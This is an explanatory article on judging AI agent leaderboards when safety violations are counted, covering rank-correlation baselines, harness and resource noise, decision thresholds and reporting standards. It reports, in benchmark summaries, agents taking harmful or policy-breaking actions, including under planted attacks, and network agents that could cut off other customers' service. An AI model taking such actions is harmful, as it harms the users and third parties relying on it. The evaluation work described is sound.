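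A ranking method also needs a rule for ties in the observed scores, which are common on safety measures because several models may have no violations. Chetverikov and colleagues' software lets users give two models tied for first rank 1, rank 2 or any value in between. Xu and colleagues split each tied position equally among the models that share it. In the formula for tau used here, a tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, which pulls tau toward zero. Tau can therefore be low on a leaderboard where many models have no violations, even if few pairs of models switch order.

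Tau also needs a baseline, because even two raw rankings can differ if they come from different tasks. An evaluator can get this baseline by calculating tau between the raw rankings from two resamples at a time. The five invented models have raw scores of 70, 60, 48, 40 and 10. If each gap has a standard error of 5.5 points, the baseline tau averages about 0.95, and about one comparison in five has at least one pair in a different order. Counting violations reverses only A and B, which gives a tau of 0.8, and that much reordering is not unusual for a new set of tasks.

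The baseline is strict because the raw and adjusted rankings come from the same tasks and share much of their sampling noise, while rankings from two resamples don't. If tau is well below the baseline, counting violations changed the order more than new tasks would. A tau near the baseline doesn't show that violations had no effect. The gap between models A and B, for example, changed by 3.8 standard errors.

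In AgentS4D, the office benchmark with planted attacks, the reordering exceeds the baseline. The completion rates of its 20 harness-model pairs were within 11 points of each other, so their raw order was already unstable. If their scores were evenly spaced, the baseline tau would be roughly 0.7 with 328 independent cases, or 0.5 to 0.6 if related cases reduced the effective number to 120. The tau between the completion and gated rankings was at most 0.07, far below either estimate.

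### The effect of leaderboard size

More models change places by chance on a long leaderboard than on a short one. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured this by changing who judged the answers. In the MultiPref dataset, both experts and crowdworkers compared answers from six models. On the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time, yet both produced the same ranking.

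Jha attributes the identical rankings largely to the small number of models. Switching from one group to the other changed the gap between two models by 2.6 percentage points (one standard deviation), while the six models were spread over about 20 points. Jha calculated how changes of the same size would affect a larger number of models spread evenly over the same range. The last two columns extend the calculation to all pairs.

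| Models | Gap between neighbors | Chance that at least one model moves | Expected reversed pairs | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% | 0.3 of 15 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% | 2.2 of 45 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% | 13 of 190 | 0.86 |

The disturbance is the same size in every row, but the expected number of reversed pairs rises more than fortyfold. Thirteen reversed pairs could therefore be a drastic change in a list of six models or ordinary noise in a list of 20.

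Jha supports the calculation by resampling the real data, which also gave a 28% chance that at least one of the six models would move. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the calculation assumes equal gaps of 4.0 points, while the real gaps ranged from 0.8 to 11.1. With the real gaps, the same formula gives about 60%, so the exact percentages in the table are doubtful. The chance of a move still increases with the number of models, because fitting more models into the same range must bring them closer together.

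Tau is easier to compare across leaderboards than a count of moved models, because it divides by the number of pairs. Tau still falls as the list grows, though under these assumptions it would level off at about 0.8. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) describes versions of tau that give more weight to the higher positions, for readers who care most about the top of the list.

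In the robot tests by Fan and colleagues, counting violations reversed 19 pairs in the tabletop ranking and only 3 in the kitchen ranking. These raw counts are misleading because the tabletop ranking had twice as many policies, most of them closely matched. As shares of all pairs, the reversals come to 12% and 8%. Even these shares need separate baselines, because closely matched policies would change places more often on a new set of episodes.

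## Deciding whether a ranking change should alter a decision

A ranking change can be statistically significant and still be too small to affect anyone's choice of model. With a million runs per model, violation rates of 1.00% and 1.05% are 3.5 standard errors apart, but for a user with 10,000 runs a day the difference is five violations a day. A difference can also matter before there is enough data to detect it. Two violations against four in 200 runs each is no real evidence of a difference, yet if the true rates were 1% and 2%, the same user would have 100 extra violations a day. A significance test can't show whether a difference matters, because that depends on the consequences for the user.

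### The smallest difference that matters

The smallest difference that matters is the gap, fixed in advance, below which a user would not change the decision. In the earlier shop example, a completed request saves $8 and a violation costs $40. At 10,000 requests a day, moving from a 2% violation rate to 1% avoids 100 violations and saves $4,000 a day. That equals the value of 500 completed requests, or five points of raw score. If the safer model completes 57% of requests instead of 60%, the shop loses $2,400 of completed work but still gains $1,600 a day overall. If it completes 54%, the shop is $800 a day worse off.

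Changing models also has a one-off cost, K, for rewriting prompts, retesting and training staff. If the shop handles N requests a day, expects to keep the new model for T days and values a completed request at V, then

smallest difference = K / (N × T × V).

The result is in points of adjusted score, where λ is the cost of a violation divided by V. Suppose the change costs $60,000 and the shop would keep the new model for 200 days.

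| Requests a day | Daily value of one point | Smallest difference that matters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8 | 37.5 points |
| 1,000 | $80 | 3.8 points |
| 10,000 | $800 | 0.4 points |

A four-point lead is a clear reason to switch for the largest shop, a marginal one for the middle shop and no reason for the smallest, so no single threshold for switching suits every reader of a leaderboard.

If a harm has no agreed price, a company can start from the number of incidents its staff could handle. If they could investigate at most 20 more a day, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the violation rate matters at 10,000 runs a day.

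Users should set the threshold before they see the results, because afterward it is easy to justify one that favors a preferred model. Zhao and Lin did this for one comparison in DeputyBench. They changed names, identifiers and other details that should not affect an agent's decision, and set a margin of five points in advance for the change in paired success. The average change over six models was −1.0 points, with a 90% interval from −3.3 to 1.3. Because the whole interval lies inside the margin, they could conclude that the average effect was too small to matter, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect. Only Gemini 4 passed this test on its own, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell by 5.4 points.

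A margin of five percentage points may be reasonable for paired success, but it would be far too wide for a violation rate. At 10,000 runs a day, it would allow 500 more violations each day.

The same comparison of interval and margin works for two models. B leads A by 6 points on safe successes, with a 95% interval from −5 to 17. A user who needs a lead of at least 3 points can't conclude either that B's lead is large enough or that the models are close enough to treat as equal.

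### Why the number of places moved is a poor guide

If 20 models lie within four points, a move of five places covers about one point. The gaps between places on the same leaderboard can also vary greatly. In DeputyBench's supplementary score, the models in eighth, ninth and tenth place are within 0.009 of each other, while the bottom two, in eleventh and twelfth, are 0.102 apart. The drop from eleventh to twelfth is therefore more than ten times as large as the drop from eighth to tenth.

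A change of leader can alter which model a company buys even when the gap is trivial. In the tabletop robot tests, the new leader after the gate was ahead by only 0.2 points. That gap is too small to justify choosing a different robot policy, but a buyer who always picks the leader would have done so.

A better measure is how much adjusted score a buyer would lose by ignoring violations, which is the top adjusted score minus the raw leader's adjusted score. This loss is 6 points for A and B under a gate, and at least 35 points in AgentS4D, where every case contained an attack. It is zero in the kitchen robot tests because the same policy leads both rankings. The loss is in the same units as the smallest difference that matters, so the buyer can compare the two directly.

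### Variation from software, computing resources and settings

Resampling the tasks shows how much a gap between models might change with other tasks, but every resample comes from runs with the same harness, computers and model settings. If those conditions favor one model, adding tasks narrows the interval around the gap without removing the bias.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect of computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource setups. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than in the strictest setup, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount.

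The increase had two causes. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents began to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

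Giving every model the same memory limit doesn't remove the problem. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages and run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A tight limit therefore favors the models that don't install the packages, an advantage that disappears when the limit is loose.

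Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. That threshold is sensible for success rates on coding tasks, but it doesn't apply to adjusted scores, because with λ = 5, a setup that shifts the violation rate by one point shifts the adjusted score by five. Anthropic didn't measure violations, but a fragile setup could make a model look safer if crashes end runs before the agent reaches a hazard.

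The harness can have a much larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from September 2026 for the same model on a set of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Testing with the Provider Adapter harness also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

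TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. The article also describes a misleading comparison that TNW had published, which put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra led by 55 points rather than 92.

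Both of Astra's scores are correct. A company that will use the adapter should care about the higher one, while anyone comparing models should use the same harness for all of them or the best available one for each. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the company's earlier scores, so an unsuitable harness can hide much of what a model can do. None of these scores accounts for violations, so they don't show whether the better harness would make an agent safer.

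Even identical settings may affect models differently. Zhao and Lin requested "medium" reasoning effort from all 12 models. In a quick check with one call per model, the setting visibly increased the reasoning of GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but not of GPT 6 Astra or Gemini 4. Zhao and Lin rightly don't claim that the models used equal computing power.

Differences in setup can also remove tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two older models because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%.

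The usual standard error already includes ordinary run-to-run variation, so adding a separate figure for it would count it twice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. For a model that solves half of 500 tasks, the usual standard error is 2.2 points with this variation included.

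The standard error of a gap needs to include variation between setups. Suppose a gap has a standard error of 1.5 points from the choice of tasks, and that it varies between reasonable setups with a standard deviation of 2 points. The combined standard error is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. Using four times as many tasks would lower it only to 2.1. An evaluator with a limited budget would often learn more by rerunning some of the tasks in a second harness than by adding tasks. With only two or three setups, reporting the gap in each is better than estimating a standard deviation.

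### When every model misses the required safety level

Some uses have a fixed safety requirement, and if no model meets it, a ranking can't justify deploying any of them. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that change the configuration of a live computer network. An agent can complete its task and still cut off another customer's service. The paper's main safety measure is the damage-free run rate, the share of runs after which every existing service still works. The target is roughly one damaging run in 100,000.

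At 10,000 runs a day, that target allows one damaging run every ten days. If A and B caused damage as often as they break rules in the invented benchmark, A would have 2,500 damaging runs a day and B would have 600. B would be much safer than A, but its rate would still be 6,000 times the limit. Bracciale and colleagues argue that raising completion from 95% to 97% is similarly irrelevant for a system this far from the target.

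Showing that a model meets such a target is also hard. By the rule of three, it takes 300,000 independent runs without damage to put the upper limit at one in 100,000. None of the 88 runs in the ANI-Gamut pilot caused damage, but even if they all had the same risk, the true rate of damage could be as high as 3.4%.

The pilot also shows that task completion can reveal little about safety. The same model attempted a set of network changes through two interfaces. It failed on all six attempts with direct command-line access and succeeded on all six with a structured interface that checked its changes and could undo them. Neither interface led to damage, which Bracciale and colleagues attribute partly to the agents giving up instead of forcing changes through, and partly to the network keeping each customer's traffic separate.

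That separation suggests a third option when every candidate fails the requirement. The user can limit what any agent can damage, or have a person approve its changes, instead of picking the least dangerous agent. The ranking becomes relevant again once these safeguards bring the remaining risk within the requirement.

### A decision sequence

After removing any model that misses a fixed requirement, a user can check a reported reversal in this order:

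1. Check that the models attempted the same tasks with comparable harnesses, resources and settings. If they didn't, compare them only on what they share.
2. Check that people have verified a sample of each model's runs, including runs with no reported violation.
3. Check that the raw gap and the adjusted gap are both clear of zero, in opposite directions.
4. Check that the reversal holds at every penalty weight the user could defend, and under a second judge.
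5. Check that the adjusted gap exceeds the smallest difference that matters.

The remedy depends on which check fails. Testing on more tasks can help when the gap between two models is too close to zero. It won't help when the order changes at a penalty of 6 and the user doesn't know whether a violation should cancel out 4 completed tasks or 8. That user needs a better estimate of the right penalty.

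A reversal that passes all five checks is a strong reason to change models, but a user can have a good reason without one. Showing that violations reversed the order requires the gaps before and after adjustment to both clearly differ from zero, whereas the choice between two models depends only on the adjusted gap. A new buyer has to choose a model even if the data can't separate two candidates, and the one with the higher adjusted score at the buyer's own penalty is still the better bet unless the other is cheaper. An existing user should ask for more evidence because switching takes time and money.

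### Mistral or Kimi for a shop

In the retail tests by Cao and colleagues, Mistral and Kimi attempted the same tasks. When the judge reported a harmful or disallowed action, software compared the agent's actions with those the task required, and it confirmed 155 of 171 reports. People confirmed 134 of 150 other judgments in a random sample. These checks do not show how many violations the judge missed.

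Kimi's 11-point lead after the gate is distinguishable from zero, but Mistral's 7-point raw lead isn't, so a true reversal remains unproven. Kimi stays ahead unless unsafe successes receive more than 61% of full credit. Nobody has repeated the test with a second judge.

The published rates aren't enough to determine which model leads under a gate for forbidden actions alone, but subtracting a penalty requires only the overall rates. Mistral's actions broke the policy in 50% of runs and Kimi's in 27%. Dividing Mistral's 0.07 lead in completion rate by the 0.23 difference in violation rates gives a crossover weight of 0.30. Kimi therefore leads for anyone who thinks a forbidden action cancels at least a third of a completed task. The difference in violation rates is about 3.7 standard errors, even if a task's four runs always gave the same result.

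The 95% interval for Kimi's gated lead runs from about 3 to 19 points. That justifies a switch for a shop that requires a lead of 3 points, but not for one that requires 5. A shop choosing between only these two models should pick Kimi.

The change of order doesn't matter to a shop that can also use GPT-5, which ranks first both before and after the penalties. But GPT-5 took an average of 124 seconds per retail task, compared with 29 for each of the others, so the second-best model matters mainly to a shop whose customers won't wait that long.

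### Gemini 4, Sol or Astra for an office

DeputyBench's top three have 95% intervals of 0.960 to 0.988 for Gemini 4, 0.954 to 0.988 for GPT 6.1 Sol and 0.946 to 0.982 for GPT 6 Astra. A paired comparison can sometimes separate models whose intervals overlap, but it would hardly help with Gemini and Sol, whose scores differ by only 0.002. Even if the errors in their scores had a correlation of 0.9, Gemini's lead would be about 0.6 standard errors. Its lead over Astra would be clear only if the correlation were about 0.86 or higher.

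The safety difference is also uncertain. Sol had 5 harmful runs and Gemini had 10, but Zhao and Lin ran each case three times, and Sol's harmful runs came from only two cases and Gemini's from six others. If each of these eight cases had been equally likely to be Sol's or Gemini's, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time.

The kind of request also matters. All of Sol's and Astra's harmful runs came from requests supported only by evidence the requester supplied, such as a screenshot. Gemini had no harmful runs on those requests, although its overall safety was lower. An office that receives many such requests might find Gemini safer.

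Zhao and Lin's scoring software seems reliable enough for large differences. On test cases written to expose its mistakes, it missed 12 of 170 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5 of 114 harmless ones. An earlier version put Doubao-Seed-Evolving ahead of Seed 2.1 Pro on paired success, and the new version reversed them on the same runs. The top three models have so few violations that a few scoring errors could also change their order.

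Gemini and Sol swap places at a penalty weight of about 6.5, which is within the range users could defend, so the choice between them depends on the office's own requests. Suppose the office receives 10,000 requests a day and one in 100 is suspicious. At the measured rates, Gemini would complete about 575 more legitimate requests than Sol and take roughly one more harmful action. Gemini would be the better choice unless the office considered a harmful action worse than losing about 645 completed requests. If half the requests were suspicious, that threshold would be 6.5. These are only illustrations, but they show why an office already using one of the three models shouldn't switch because of this ranking.

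### A model for a hospital

The MOOVE ranking by Elhassan and colleagues fails at the first step because the models answered different cases. Specialties chose models that suited their own work, and the share of answers that clinicians rated harmful or inaccurate ranged from zero for general surgery to 89.9% for heart-trace images.

With differences this large, the mix of cases can create a gap between equally safe models. Suppose two models both fail on 90% of heart traces and 4% of questions about reproductive health. If heart traces make up a tenth of the first model's cases and none of the second's, their overall failure rates are 12.6% and 4%. Collecting more votes on the same unequal mix would make this false gap look more certain.

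A hospital therefore shouldn't choose a model from the adjusted order, but it can use the ratings to decide which models to test. It could take the models with low failure rates in the relevant specialty, give them all the same cases, and set a maximum rate of harmful answers before looking at preference.

### What a leaderboard should publish

Readers can't do most of these checks with only a table of final scores. A leaderboard should publish a file recording every run, including whether the agent reached a hazard, the type of each violation and which tasks come from the same source. Readers could then calculate paired differences, apply their own penalty and count how many separate tasks produced the violations. A leaderboard that keeps its tasks secret to prevent developers from training on them can still publish this file with ID numbers in place of the task descriptions.

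The file needs some information about how the evaluators produced it:

- The harness and its version, the reasoning effort and other model settings, and the dates of the runs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already explains the two harnesses behind its results.
- The time limit and computing resources. Anthropic recommends stating both the guaranteed amount and the point at which the system stops a task, because a single figure leaves no room for brief peaks in memory use.
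- The full safety rules, the judge's instructions, and the judge's misses and false alarms for each model, with the number of cases behind them.
- The penalty weight in completed tasks per run with a violation, and the range of weights over which the leader stays first.

Reporting violation types separately matters because users face different risks. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that one safety score can't cover everything needed to keep a robot under control. They propose separate measures for seven properties, including whether the robot uses functions without permission, how quickly a person can intervene and whether the robot leaves a complete record of its actions. Given only an average, a buyer who needs fast human intervention could choose a robot that scores well overall but allows only slow intervention.

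Evaluators should also keep the full transcripts and final system states, even if they can't publish everything for privacy or security reasons. Zhao and Lin applied their improved scoring software to 20,022 old runs without running any model again. They haven't yet released DeputyBench's data, so outsiders can't calculate the paired difference between Gemini and Sol.
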